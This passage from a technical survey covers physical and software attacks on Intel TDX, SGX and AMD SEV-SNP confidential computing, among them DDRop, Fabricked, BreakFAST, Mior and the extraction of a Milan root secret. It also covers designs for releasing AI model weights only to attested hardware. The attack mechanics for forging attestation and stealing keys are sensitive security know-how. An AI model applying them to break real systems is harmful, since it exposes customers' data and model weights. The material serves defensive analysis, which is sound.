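Ciphertext hiding blocks reads by host software, but not by an interposer on the memory bus. On a Zen 5 server with the feature available, Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from OpenSSL running in a confidential VM, even though OpenSSL's ECDSA code is constant-time.

The damage differs from that on Intel's systems. The researchers took one of the customer's keys from the VM. Web servers, for example, use keys of this kind to prove their identity to browsers, so a thief could impersonate the customer's service. The researchers did not report extracting the attestation key that AMD's security processor uses.

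### A genuine GPU in the wrong computer

Chuang and colleagues then used the forged Intel reports against NVIDIA's GPUs. Their target was dstack, software from the company Phala for running packaged applications in TDX. The deception has a simple structure:

1. The operator forges a TDX quote that describes exactly the software the customer expects.
2. The operator obtains a valid attestation from an NVIDIA GPU in a different computer.
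3. The customer's verifier finds that both the CPU's and the GPU's evidence pass, and the customer sends the data.
4. The work runs on a machine with no protection at all, where the operator can read everything.

They tried this with a tool for hosting Jupyter notebooks, which are documents that contain runnable code, and with a chat front end for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running outside any TEE, and the attack did not require extracting a key from a GPU. The operator of such a chat service could read every prompt while the service displayed a valid GPU report.

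A nonce doesn't stop the deception, because it proves only that a report is new, and the operator can pass the customer's nonce to the distant GPU. The report's content doesn't help much either. Gu and colleagues describe the report as a set of measurements plus a block of data identifying the GPU's firmware and driver. Neither part identifies the VM using the GPU or the processor that VM runs on.

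The driver and verifier inside the VM normally provide the missing link. The customer can trust the GPU evidence they collect only because the CPU's report covers both programs.

Several designs make this link explicit. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system that puts the NVIDIA report and server details into the part of the TDX quote that a VM can fill with its own data. Intel (2026) offers a service that checks a confidential VM and its NVIDIA GPUs together. A draft submitted to the IETF, the internet's standards body, defines a combined result for TDX VMs and NVIDIA GPUs on Microsoft's Azure cloud, so that customers can confirm that the VM and GPUs belong together before releasing secrets.

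These measures make it harder for a host to combine reports from different machines, as long as the CPU's report is genuine. They fail if an attacker can forge that report, because the attacker then also controls its data field. Trusted I/O has the same limit. It lets the CPU's trusted component open the session with the device, which is better evidence of a physical connection than a VM's software can give, but an attacker could also forge a quote showing such a connection.

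Even having the GPU in the right computer would not protect the customer, because the VM checks the GPU during startup but the GPU doesn't check the VM. An operator could attach a genuine GPU in confidential mode to an ordinary VM, where the driver's keys are exposed, and the GPU would still produce valid reports.

### WireTap and Battering RAM

Two attacks on older DDR4 servers came shortly before TEE.fail. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue, recorded ciphertexts much as TEE.fail did and recovered SGX attestation keys, using equipment that cost about $1,000, according to Keysight (2025). Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used an interposer costing under $50 to make two addresses point to the same memory. The attack could read and write SGX enclave memory at will and falsify attestation on SEV-SNP.

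### DDRop: memory that misses an update

Changing the contents of memory is harder on DDR5, whose redesigned command format blocks the method used in Battering RAM. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) found in *DDRop* that an attacker can succeed by dropping a write instead of redirecting it. Their interposer makes the memory module discard the write and keeps the module's error signal from reaching the processor, so the old ciphertext stays in place and still decrypts correctly.

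In the earlier bank balance example, the host had to save Monday's ciphertext and put it back on Wednesday. With DDRop, Tuesday's update never reaches memory. The attack breaks the assumption that memory holds whatever the processor last sent to it, which the encryption does not check.

DDRop's parts cost $159 per system when the researchers built ten, excluding labour and development. TEE.fail's equipment was bulky and had to slow the memory bus, which might alert a careful operator or customer. DDRop's board runs at full speed and takes minutes to install, after which the attacker can do everything through software. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the researchers claim the first active interposer attack on DDR5 and the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system.

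#### Full control on TDX

When the TDX module adds a page to a trust domain's private page tables, it first fills the page with empty entries. DDRop drops those writes, so the page keeps data the attacker prepared, and the module treats that data as valid entries. The attacker's own trust domain can then reach any physical address in the server. De Meulemeester and colleagues say this step works every time.

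They used it in two ways. The first targeted another customer's trust domain. Its control data, which includes the bit that controls debugging, sits in main memory encrypted with its own key. Without that key, the attacker can only overwrite the data with something that decrypts to noise. Each attempt has a 50% chance of switching debugging on, so five attempts would succeed about 97% of the time. The hypervisor can then read the victim's memory in plaintext through the official debugging interface and restore the original control data. The victim keeps running, and its attestation looks normal.

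In the second case, the attacker launched a trust domain containing a backdoor. The finished launch hash sits in main memory, encrypted with a key that the attacker's trust domain uses, so the attacker could replace it with the hash of a legitimate program. The TDX module then issued a valid report that described the legitimate program instead of the backdoored one. TEE.fail had forged reports by stealing a key, whereas here Intel's own components signed the false report.

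The two integrity settings of TDX make a difference to one of these cases:

| | Logical integrity (default) | Cryptographic integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Switching on debugging in a victim's trust domain | Works | Blocked |
| Forging the launch hash of the attacker's own trust domain | Works | Works |

Cryptographic integrity detects data written under another trust domain's key, which protects a customer whose VM is already running. It does not help a new customer decide where to send a secret, because the attestation report may describe software that the machine isn't running.

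#### Scalable SGX and SEV-SNP

Dropped writes also affect SEV-SNP and Scalable SGX, the large-memory version of SGX. Neither guarantees freshness, so an attacker can make protected software keep using out-of-date data. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* describes the impact on SEV-SNP as more limited than on TDX. De Meulemeester and colleagues claim forged reports on TDX but only interference with protected VMs on AMD. That interference is still serious for a VM that, say, records which users have lost their access rights, because it might keep using the old list.

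### Is the attacker in the building?

Intel and AMD both said that these attacks fall outside their threat models. Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by citing a 2021 document that had already set this limit, and said that its memory encryption gives "no integrity or anti-replay protection against attackers with physical capabilities". AMD responded to TEE.fail by citing a table in its SEV-SNP white paper. SC Media reports that both companies gave the same answer to DDRop.

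The replies accurately reflect the vendors' technical documents, but customers mostly hear a different promise. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), a news article on the attacks, blames companies large and small for exaggerated promises and misconceptions about TEEs. De Meulemeester and colleagues argue that confidential computing is meant to protect data even from the cloud provider, which owns the building that houses the servers. NVIDIA and the Confidential Computing Consortium both list attacks on the memory bus among the threats to address.

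The vendors' exclusion of physical attacks matters little to a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company and worries about other tenants or a hacked administrator account, because guards and locked cages protect the servers. A company that wants to keep data from the provider itself gets much less protection than it may expect. De Meulemeester and colleagues write that attackers could gain physical access through technicians who work on the racks, tampering during delivery, or authorities who compel access, and DDRop needs only one brief visit.

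The reply fails for services that let strangers supply the machines. Many blockchain projects accept any server, anywhere, that presents a valid attestation report. Chuang and colleagues observe that server TEEs rely on the operator for physical security, but that these projects use TEEs so that nobody has to trust the operator.

The theft of Intel's signing keys also weakens the argument about guarded data centres. An attacker needs physical access to only one genuine machine, which doesn't have to be the customer's. A dishonest administrator could buy a server, extract its key at home and use it to forge quotes that present ordinary VMs at work as confidential ones, without opening a rack there. A customer who accepts any valid Intel certificate would not notice.

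Customers can close that route by checking who owns the machine. Intel's advice is that relying parties should understand the physical protection of the platforms they trust, and that owners can show which platforms they control by identifying their certificates. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, compares several ways of doing this:

| Method | How it identifies the operator | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
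| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The owner signs a certificate for the machine's unique identifier | SGX and TDX only |
| AMD's VLEK | AMD derives the signing key from a seed for each cloud provider | SEV-SNP only; meant for cloud providers |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | A separate security chip, or a virtual version of one, confirms the provider | Adds 300 to 550 ms and a further component to trust |
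| TEE Anchor | Any organisation signs a certificate for the chip's identifier | The organisation must guard its own machines |

Sakurai, who developed TEE Anchor, measured about 5 ms of extra checking time on TDX. TEE Anchor's certificate names a particular chip, so it won't match a report relayed from another machine or a quote forged with another chip's key. Apple's hardware ledger for Private Cloud Compute, its AI service, also limits which machines can receive users' data.

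All of these methods require the customer to trust the operator again. They show that a machine belongs to a known company, but the customer must then rely on that company to keep its staff and suppliers from fitting an interposer. They would stop an administrator with a server at home, but not a technician inside the provider's data centre. This resembles ANSSI's recommendation to use confidential computing as an extra layer on machines whose operator the customer already trusts.

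### What a redesign would cost

Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, microcode cannot update the memory encryption engine in current processors. A real fix needs new chips, with encryption that produces a new ciphertext at every write to stop TEE.fail, and freshness to stop DDRop. The original SGX had both, but it used about a quarter more memory and needed extra checks at each access. Sakurai notes that Intel discontinued the version of SGX for personal computers partly for performance reasons, and doesn't expect a hardware fix soon.

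Researchers have proposed authenticated channels between the processor and the memory modules, which would defeat replay with less overhead than a tree of checksums. The modules would need to hold keys, so memory makers would have to change their products along with Intel and AMD. *SecDDR* (2022), which focuses on protecting this connection, described how tampering with the command and address signals of a write could leave stale data in memory. DDRop exploits a weakness of this kind.

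A partial fix might guarantee freshness only for the data that the rest of the protection depends on, such as page tables, launch hashes and debug settings. With one 8-byte entry per 4 KB page, the page tables would take up 1/512 of memory, or about 2 GB on a server with 1 TB, which is eight times the 256 MB limit of the original SGX. This fix could block the takeover of TDX, but an attacker could still replay a customer's own data and watch it for repeated ciphertexts.

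Neither Intel nor AMD has announced a server processor with freshness for all its memory. AMD lists mitigations for physical attacks among the features of its EPYC 9006 series but does not say which attacks they address. It has been more specific about its new Versal TR chips, which are meant for defence systems, network equipment and industrial infrastructure. According to TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, they carry a layer of sensors that detects attempts to probe the silicon and stops the chip from starting if someone removes the layer. The sensors protect the chip's own silicon, not the wires to its memory. Samples are due in the second half of 2027.

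## Attacks by a malicious host on AMD SEV-SNP

In 2026, researchers published a series of attacks on SEV-SNP that run entirely in software. The attacker controls only the hypervisor and, in some cases, the motherboard's firmware, and AMD's threat model treats both as hostile. AMD therefore cannot rule these attacks out of scope, as it can TEE.fail and DDRop, which both need an interposer on the memory bus.

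Four of the attacks, Fabricked, BreakFAST, Staleus and Mior, come from one group at ETH Zurich. The group calls them interconnect corruption attacks, or XCA, because they exploit the network inside the processor that carries data between its parts.

### Fabricked

An EPYC processor contains several chips in one package, connected by a network that AMD calls the Infinity Fabric. The fabric has one set of routing rules for addresses that lead to main memory and another for addresses that lead to devices such as network cards. The Platform Security Processor (PSP) sets the memory rules early in startup and protects them from changes. The motherboard's firmware sets the device rules, because the board's maker knows which devices the board carries.

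The firmware is supposed to have the PSP lock the device rules after setting them. Schlüter and colleagues modified the firmware to skip that step. The PSP did not check for the lock before starting SEV-SNP, so the host could still change the rules.

When a main core accesses an address in main memory, the fabric follows the memory rules, but when the PSP did so, the fabric checked the device rules first. A host could therefore write a device rule that covered part of main memory, and the fabric would divert any data the PSP wrote there. The researchers could not tell whether this was a hardware bug or AMD intended it.

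The PSP makes its most sensitive writes when it sets up the Reverse Map Table (RMP), which records the owner of every memory page and protects its own memory. In the attack, those writes never reached memory. The PSP checked that the table's address belonged to main memory, but it relied on its own map of the system, which did not reflect the altered rules. It reported a successful start, and the hypervisor could then edit the table.

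With the RMP under its control, the hypervisor can overwrite the page in which the PSP keeps a VM's launch hash and its debug setting. The PSP encrypts this page but does not check it for tampering. The researchers used it in two ways:

- **Reading and writing a customer's memory.** Changing the ciphertext at the right place has a 50% chance of switching debugging on, much as in DDRop, and the hypervisor can retry until it works. In 1,006 runs it took 1.97 attempts on average and 1.59 milliseconds. The PSP's own debug commands then decrypt or replace any page. The VM cannot detect the failed attempts or the change, which comes after the customer has checked the attestation report.
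- **Forging attestation.** The hypervisor starts a harmless VM and copies its encrypted launch hash. It then starts a malicious VM and puts the copied hash in place of the real one. The PSP signs a valid report that describes the harmless software. This worked every time.

For a customer with a confidential GPU, the loss extends to the GPU's traffic, because the VM's memory holds the driver's encryption keys.

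Some motherboards accept only firmware signed by their maker, which would stop an ordinary administrator from installing a modified version. SEV-SNP does not depend on this check, and the check offers no protection against the cloud provider, since large providers often have their own motherboards.

Schlüter and colleagues told AMD about the flaw in August 2025. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, published on 14 April 2026, rates its severity 5.9 out of 10. The score reflects a serious loss of integrity for the VM but no loss of confidentiality, although the researchers could read all the VM's memory. AMD's summary mentions only "some Zen 5-based products", but the notice lists fixes for the EPYC 7003 series (Zen 3), the 8004 and 9004 series (Zen 4) and the 9005 series (Zen 5).

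### BreakFAST, Staleus and Mior

AMD describes the Fabricked flaw as a missing check on the lock. The other three attacks show that the lock was one of several things the PSP relied on without checking when it used the interconnect.

**BreakFAST** shows that an address the PSP treats as memory can lead to control registers instead. The chip contains small internal components with their own control registers, and the hypervisor can choose where in the address space those registers appear. The hypervisor cannot change most of their contents, because the interconnect gives its requests the lowest privilege and the PSP's requests the highest.

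*BREAKFAST*, by Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, describes a "confused deputy" attack, in which an attacker gets a privileged component, here the PSP, to misuse its authority. The hypervisor makes another component's registers overlap with the memory of a VM it controls, then requests a routine operation on that memory from the PSP. The PSP's write goes to those registers instead of the memory.

The researchers used an undocumented component called FASTREG to reach the network that configures the whole chip. They switched off the checks that keep devices out of confidential VMs, then enabled debugging and forged attestation. The attack succeeded every time on Zen 4 and Zen 5 chips, took between 1 and 25 milliseconds, and did not require modified firmware.

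The researchers partly blame AMD for giving the PSP full privilege even when it handles an ordinary request from the hypervisor. If the PSP had lower privilege for such requests, the interconnect might have refused the diverted write.

Processor cores keep recent data in caches and write it back to main memory later, so memory often holds outdated values. Normally, the hardware checks the caches whenever any part of the chip reads or writes memory. XCA's *Staleus* (2026) explains that one register controls this check for requests from the Platform Security Processor (PSP), and that the hypervisor could change that register. With the check off, the PSP read outdated values from memory, and cores' caches later overwrote the PSP's data with older copies.

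The attack breaks the assumption that the PSP and the main cores see the same memory. This is another failure of freshness, this time inside the processor package. The attack needs only control of the hypervisor and succeeded every time on one Zen 4 and one Zen 5 processor. Besides switching on debugging, the researchers injected code into a VM and, according to Schlüter and Shinde's *STALEUS* (2026), biased the Linux kernel's random number generator, which programs use to generate encryption keys.

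**Mior**, which researchers made public in November 2026, attacks the setup of the RMP, as Fabricked did. Fabricked made the PSP's writes disappear. In the new attack, according to XCA's *Mior* (2026), the fabric sends the PSP's reads and writes to a device that the attacker controls. The researchers used a graphics card because they believe the PSP reads its values back to check them. The card stored the values and returned them correctly, so the check passed while part of the real table in main memory stayed uninitialised.

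The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the memory attack worked in all 1,000 attempts and that the team could also forge attestation. Both worked with ciphertext hiding turned on. That feature stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory, but in these attacks the PSP decrypts the data for the hypervisor. The attacker needs control of the hypervisor, the motherboard's firmware and a PCIe device, and servers used for GPU rental already have such a device.

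The team ran Mior on a single Zen 5 chip and considers Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected. It describes Mior as a separate flaw, unrelated to the fix for Fabricked. But the PSP's requests for main memory could still reach a device, which suggests that AMD had not removed the second cause of Fabricked.

### StackWarp and Skyfall: leaks and errors in the cores

Two other attacks from 2026 don't involve the PSP or the interconnect. They exploit features that make the main cores faster.

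*StackWarp*, which Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues at the German security institute CISPA published in January, targets the stack, where a program keeps temporary data and the addresses to return to after each subroutine. A register called the stack pointer marks the current position, and AMD's cores have a stack engine that updates it ahead of the rest of the core. The researchers found that, on servers that run two threads on each core at once, a hostile host could use the stack engine to shift the stack pointer of a confidential VM. The VM's program then reads the wrong data or returns to the wrong place.

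The attacker can exploit the errors without seeing decrypted memory. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD* (2026) reports that the researchers recovered an RSA-2048 private key from a single faulty signature, got past the password checks of OpenSSH (a remote login program) and sudo (which grants administrator rights), and ran their own code in the VM's kernel. CISPA lists all AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5 as affected. Customers can set a policy, visible in the attestation report, that forbids two threads per core. This should also block the attack, with some loss of speed.

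Skyfall, by a team from ETH Zurich and Google, reads data instead of altering it. A core predicts where in its cache a value sits from a short hash of the address, and checks the full address afterwards. Because two addresses can have the same hash, the core may briefly use the wrong data and leave traces that an attacker can measure. AMD had already dealt with attacks of this kind in July 2025 by clearing sensitive data from the cache. But Skyfall shows that the hashes also cover physical addresses, which the earlier attacks had not used, and that the existing mitigations had gaps.

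One gap appears when the hypervisor deliberately makes a VM fail to start, because the core has already loaded part of the VM's saved registers into its cache and doesn't do the usual cleanup. The team recovered register values and a disk-encryption key this way. To get the key, they altered the test VM's kernel so that it paused while the key was in the registers. A real attacker would have to single-step the VM to the same point.

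Skyfall leaks secrets such as disk keys, which may be all an attacker wants. Unlike the interconnect attacks, it doesn't forge reports or change memory directly.

### The root secret of EPYC Milan chips

AMD's versioned signing keys let customers tell patched servers from unpatched ones, because an attacker who breaks old firmware can sign reports only for old versions. The scheme assumes that nobody can obtain the root secret fused into the chip, from which all the keys derive.

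This assumption failed on AMD's EPYC 7003 series (code-named Milan). In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the root secret from these chips in two stages, without physical access.

The first stage, MilanLaunchy, runs the attacker's code on the PSP. It exploits a flaw that AMD disclosed in 2021, in which Milan checks the signature on the encrypted firmware but not on the decrypted result. The flawed code is built into the chip, so no update can remove it. AMD had contained the problem by raising the version number of later firmware, so an attacker could still load the old firmware but would receive only the key for its lower version.

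The second stage, BadFuse, removed that limit. Milan stores the root secret in fuses, tiny connections that the factory sets once. The chip blocks the PSP's later firmware from reading the secret fuses but not from writing to them. Shen and Qin found two ways to use write access to obtain the secret. In one, they made the chip accept their own firmware with the highest possible version number, which gave it access to the key from which all the others are derived. In the other, they inferred the secret from how changes to the fuses affected the keys derived from it.

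With the root secret, an attacker can even sign reports for versions that AMD has not released. A host running vulnerable firmware, or no SEV-SNP at all, can then sign a report that shows the latest fixes, so the version number in a Milan report is not evidence of what the host is running. Researchers had extracted such secrets in 2021 by disturbing the chip's power supply, but they had to open the server to do it.

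The first stage does not work on Zen 4 and Zen 5 chips, which also check a hash of the decrypted firmware. Shen and Qin demonstrated the second stage only on Milan. AMD says one of the BreakFAST flaws could lead to arbitrary code running on the PSP of Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors, so it also matters whether later chips protect their fuses against writing.

The two researchers reported BadFuse to AMD in April 2026. AMD replied that it did not believe any action was necessary, because the attack depends on MilanLaunchy, which exploits an already disclosed flaw. BadFuse does depend on MilanLaunchy, but AMD's argument is weak because the company introduced versioned keys precisely for the case in which an attacker controls old firmware.

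The keys that AMD derives for individual cloud providers (VLEKs) do not solve the problem either. According to Shen and Qin, a VLEK reaches the server protected by the chip's versioned key. An outsider with a Milan server would not have a provider's VLEK, but a dishonest employee of the provider might be able to recover it.

### AMD's ratings and fixes

AMD gives fixes to server makers and cloud providers before it publishes the flaws, so most dates in the last column precede publication.

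| Attack | Published | Processors | AMD's rating and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackWarp | January 2026 | Zen 1 to Zen 5 | 4.6; microcode in July and October 2025 |
| Fabricked | April 2026 | EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004, 9005 | 5.9; firmware between 26 November and 15 December 2025 |
| BreakFAST | May 2026 | Shown on Zen 4 and Zen 5; one of two flaws also affects EPYC 7003 | 8.5 and 5.9; firmware on the same dates as for Fabricked |
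| Milan root secret | May 2026 | EPYC 7003 | No action |
| Staleus | August 2026 | Shown on Zen 4 and Zen 5 | Accepted as within the threat model; advisory issued |
| Mior | November 2026 | Shown on Zen 5 | Security firmware dated 12 August 2026; platform firmware planned for December |
| Skyfall | November 2026 | EPYC | Microcode dated 12 August 2026; platform firmware planned for November |

SecurityWeek reports that AMD rated StackWarp as low severity. AMD (2026) scored the BreakFAST flaws in its May bulletin, giving 8.5 to the one that could let an attacker control the PSP.

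### Finding a fix in an attestation report

For some flaws AMD publishes the lowest firmware version that contains the fix, and the customer's verifier can reject any report that shows an older one. For Fabricked, the relevant number is that of the SEV-SNP firmware:

| Processors | Lowest safe version | Fix released to server makers |
|---|---|---|
| EPYC 7003 | 29, with mitigation bit 4 | 2 December 2025 |
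| EPYC 8004 and 9004 | 28 | 15 December 2025 |
| EPYC 9005 | 5 | 26 November 2025 |

A mitigation bit is a flag for one particular fix. AMD writes the version numbers in hexadecimal, so 29 appears in its notice as 0x1D.

Suppose a customer rents a VM on an EPYC 9005 server that still has AMD's firmware from June 2025. The VM's attestation reports have a genuine signature and show version 4. Fabricked would let the host forge the launch hash in these reports, but not the version, because the firmware has only the key for version 4. A verifier that requires at least version 5 therefore withholds the customer's secrets, even if the launch hash looks right, but one that accepts any validly signed report would miss the problem.

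This check has several limits. On EPYC 7003 chips, an attacker with the root secret can forge the version as well. On 24 September 2026, AMD removed the version numbers and mitigation bits for BreakFAST from its bulletin. The same firmware packages fix both BreakFAST and Fabricked, so meeting the Fabricked minimum suggests that a machine also has the BreakFAST fix, but operators can update the SEV-SNP firmware without installing the rest of a package.

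Customers also learn about the flaws late. AMD published the minimum versions for Fabricked about four months after it had released the last of the main server fixes. Schlüter and colleagues point out that cloud providers have to hear of a flaw before their customers so that they can install the patches, although in this threat model the provider may be the attacker. Customers can narrow the gap by routinely requiring recent firmware, without waiting for a particular flaw to become public.

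### Design or research attention?

The number of findings partly reflects one ETH Zurich group's work on AMD processors. The group found all four interconnect attacks and, earlier, RMPocalypse, which attacked the RMP's setup and affected every AMD processor with SEV-SNP. AMD has published much of the code the group needed, and the group could buy a motherboard that accepts modified firmware. Each attack also made the next one easier to find, since the researchers already understood the interconnect.

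The flaws cluster in one place, which researchers' attention does not explain. XCA traces the attacks to a mismatch: AMD designed the interconnect for speed, but SEV-SNP also needs it to be secure. AMD has to anticipate every setting that untrusted software might use to mislead the PSP.

In its February bulletin, AMD (2026) lists 20 flaws, 11 of which affect SEV-SNP. AMD's own staff found all 11 through internal audits. At least two concern the setup of the RMP, where outside researchers also found weaknesses. The audits reflect well on AMD, but a count of published flaws is a poor measure of security, because a company that looks harder for flaws will report more of them.

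There is less evidence on whether similar attacks would work against Intel's TDX. Staleus does not apply, because TDX has no separate security processor whose view of memory could differ from that of the main cores. Fabricked might have an equivalent, since TDX also runs on boards with untrusted firmware, but Schlüter and colleagues could not experiment on Intel's closed startup checks. They note that Google's security review considered malicious firmware and found no weakness, while complaining about the lack of specifications and source code.

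TDX has also been broken through software alone, for example through a live-migration flaw that Google found. SecurityWeek's *Confidential VMs Hacked via New Ahoi Attacks* describes Heckler, an attack in which a hypervisor injects interrupts when the VM's software does not expect them. Heckler worked against both TDX and SEV-SNP.

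## Releasing model weights only to attested hardware

A forged attestation report does the most harm when the TEE guards something a thief needs to copy only once, such as a model's weights. The weights may have cost millions of dollars to train, and anyone with a copy can run the model elsewhere indefinitely. Developers still have a reason to put their models on computers they don't control, because some customers refuse to send their data to the developer.

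### Three parties with different fears

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, distinguishes three parties. The model owner wants to hide the weights from the other two, and the data owner wants to hide prompts and answers from the other two. The service provider, which operates the machines, wants to assure both owners that it cannot read the weights, prompts or answers.

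Hosted code can also threaten the operator. Ordinary containers share their server's operating-system kernel, so a malicious one that exploits a kernel bug can take over the server. Putting each workload in its own VM reduces this danger. Making the VM confidential doesn't reduce the danger further, and it stops the operator from scanning what runs inside.

The usual arrangements protect either the model or the data. If customers use a model through the developer's online service, the developer keeps the weights but receives the prompts. Customers who download an open model can keep their prompts private, but the developer has to give the weights away. NVIDIA presents confidential computing as a way to protect both.

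Developers are already losing business because data owners distrust them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*, the aerospace company Northrop Grumman runs open models on servers cut off from outside networks. A large US utility cancelled a test of Anthropic's Fable model because Anthropic would not make a permanent promise to retain none of the utility's data.

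### What GPU support added

Before GPUs had a confidential mode, a model owner could release a decryption key to an attested confidential VM, but the VM then had to pass the weights to an ordinary GPU in plaintext. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this approach "not airtight". It relies on the hypervisor or other hardware to prevent anyone else from accessing the GPU.

*Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a system that Anthropic was working on in June 2025 because not all of the chips that run AI models supported confidential computing. A small program called the loader runs in its own VM, where it decrypts the weights and prompts, sends them to the chip and encrypts the answers. The rest of the server software handles only encrypted data, so it can change often without endangering the weights. The loader accepts only programs that Anthropic's build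 system has signed after several engineers have reviewed them.

A security chip measures each stage of the loader's startup, and a key server releases the decryption keys only if the measurements match the expected values. The loader protects the weights from someone who breaks into Anthropic's other software, but not from a dishonest cloud provider, because Anthropic would still rely on its cloud providers to secure the hypervisor and the building.

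With a confidential GPU, the model owner no longer has to trust the hypervisor. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two designs. In the first, the GPU would fetch the decryption key itself, so the CPU would only pass along ciphertext and would need no protection. In the second, which the H100 uses, a confidential VM sits between the model owner and the GPU, so the owner has to verify attestations from both the CPU and the GPU before releasing the key.

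### NVIDIA's reference design

NVIDIA released its design for confidential containers for general use in May 2026. A companion guide, which NVIDIA last updated on 1 June, applies it to proprietary models on customers' own machines. Each Kubernetes pod, or group of containers, runs in its own small confidential VM. The design combines the steps that NVIDIA lists for key release with the rules on encrypted delivery in NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*:

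| Step | What happens | What the operator can see |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | The model owner encrypts the weights, signs the container image and keeps control of the key | Encrypted files and their size |
| Scheduling | Kubernetes chooses a server with GPUs in confidential mode and starts the VM | Which workload runs where, and on how many GPUs |
| Startup | Software in the VM downloads and unpacks the container image, so the host doesn't have to | The download, as ciphertext if the owner encrypted the image |
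| Evidence | An agent in the VM collects the CPU and GPU reports and sends them to the key service | That a request is under way |
| Check | An attestation service compares the reports with expected values and can pass the GPU's report to NVIDIA's own service | Nothing, if the model owner runs the check elsewhere |
| Release | The key service issues a token, and the VM uses it to obtain the key | Whether the workload starts, but not the key |
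| Loading | The VM decrypts the weights in protected memory and sends them to the GPU | Encrypted traffic on the bus, and its volume |
| Serving | The model answers requests | The timing and size of requests, and whether the workload is healthy |

An administrator can normally open a command line inside a running container. According to NVIDIA, an agent in the VM blocks this under a policy that the host cannot change. The operator can still route requests, monitor the service and restart it.

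The largest configuration supported in NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* is eight B200s, which have about 1.46 TB of usable memory in total. Pattern Labs and Anthropic estimate that the largest models have up to a few trillion parameters, so some would not fit even at one byte per weight. Customers need a paid licence to use confidential mode in production. Red Hat's version of the design was still a technology preview.

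### Where the key is, and what the policy accepts

Because the customer's site holds only ciphertext until the key arrives, whoever controls the key service controls the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to put it:

- **The cloud provider's key service.** This is the most convenient choice. But an attacker who takes over the model owner's cloud account can edit the release policy and decrypt the weights without any TEE, and the provider itself could do the same.
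- **The model owner's own server.** This avoids both problems. The owner must then protect a service that is reachable over the internet and write code that checks attestation reports correctly.
- **Inside the TEE.** The key never leaves protected memory. Some TEEs have no permanent storage, however, so the key may disappear when the VM stops.

For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a model needs to load.

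The policy must also identify the right software. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* explains that when one confidential VM covers a whole server, the launch measurement is the same for every container started later, so any container could request a key meant for another. The company had to add a separate proof of identity for each workload, so that the same program started with different options gets no key. NVIDIA's design avoids much of this problem by giving each pod its own VM.

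If the owner leaves old versions on the approved list, an attacker can also start one with a known flaw, pass attestation without forging anything, and use the flaw to take the weights.

NVIDIA lists AMD's EPYC 7003 series as supported, but Shen and Qin showed that a hostile host can forge these chips' attestation reports. A careful model owner would therefore not release keys to EPYC 7003 servers, even though the reference design allows them.

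#### Checking the software that handles both secrets

The program inside the TEE can read both the weights and the prompts. If the model owner builds it, the data owner cannot be sure that it doesn't copy the prompts. If the operator builds it, the model owner cannot be sure that it doesn't copy the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend publishing the source code and making the build reproducible, so that each party can compile the program and check that its measurement matches the one in the attestation report.

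Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* points out that attestation therefore has to serve both the model owner and customers. The owner checks the machine before releasing the key, and customers check it before sending prompts.

In September 2026, the company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, a proposed open standard that lets model owners sign the conditions under which a machine may decrypt their weights. Owners can also withdraw access later, but refusing future key requests does not by itself erase a key that a running VM already holds.

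Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) reports that OPAQUE tested the exchange on an H100 and on separate Intel and AMD servers. The public test suite's 91 checks use synthetic certificates and skip GPU signature verification, so passing them shows that the protocol's logic works but doesn't establish that a particular machine is secure.

### What remains exposed after the key is released

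**Flaws in the application.** The serving program has to read requests from outsiders while the decrypted weights are in its memory. A bug in how it reads those requests could let an attacker run code inside the TEE, where the hardware no longer protects the weights.

A customer can send a model many prompts and train a rival model on the answers. A developer that runs its own service can watch for this, but under NVIDIA's design the model owner sees neither prompts nor answers, so it cannot detect this copying or harmful uses of the model. Anthropic suggests that its loader could require a signature from a safety classifier, a program that screens requests, before running the model.

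The loader could also limit how much data leaves the server, which would slow a thief who found a flaw in it. Suppose the weights take up 400 GB and the limit is 4 KB per second, enough for about 1,000 tokens of four bytes each. Copying the weights would take

$$\frac{400 \times 10^9\ \text{bytes}}{4 \times 10^3\ \text{bytes per second}} = 10^8\ \text{seconds},$$

or a little over three years. This works only if the limit covers every route out of the server, and a busy service would need a higher one. It does nothing to stop a customer from training a rival on the answers.

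The operator can deny service by stopping the VM or by blocking its connection to the key service. NVIDIA recommends running several copies of the application. The key service needs copies too, because a model cannot load if it restarts while that service is down.

NVIDIA warns that a hostile host can manipulate the storage it attaches to a container, and that ordinary settings from Kubernetes are untrusted. An attacker could also steal the encrypted weights and keep them until they obtain the key or can break the cipher.

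NVIDIA advertises "absolute IP protection from the host" but puts most physical attacks out of scope and recommends physically secure data centres. That advice suits a public cloud better than the on-premises deployments this design is meant for, where the model owner wants to protect the weights from the customer who owns the building. The key service has to accept any report with a valid signature, even if the signing key was stolen through an attack like TEE.fail.

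### Proprietary models on other people's machines

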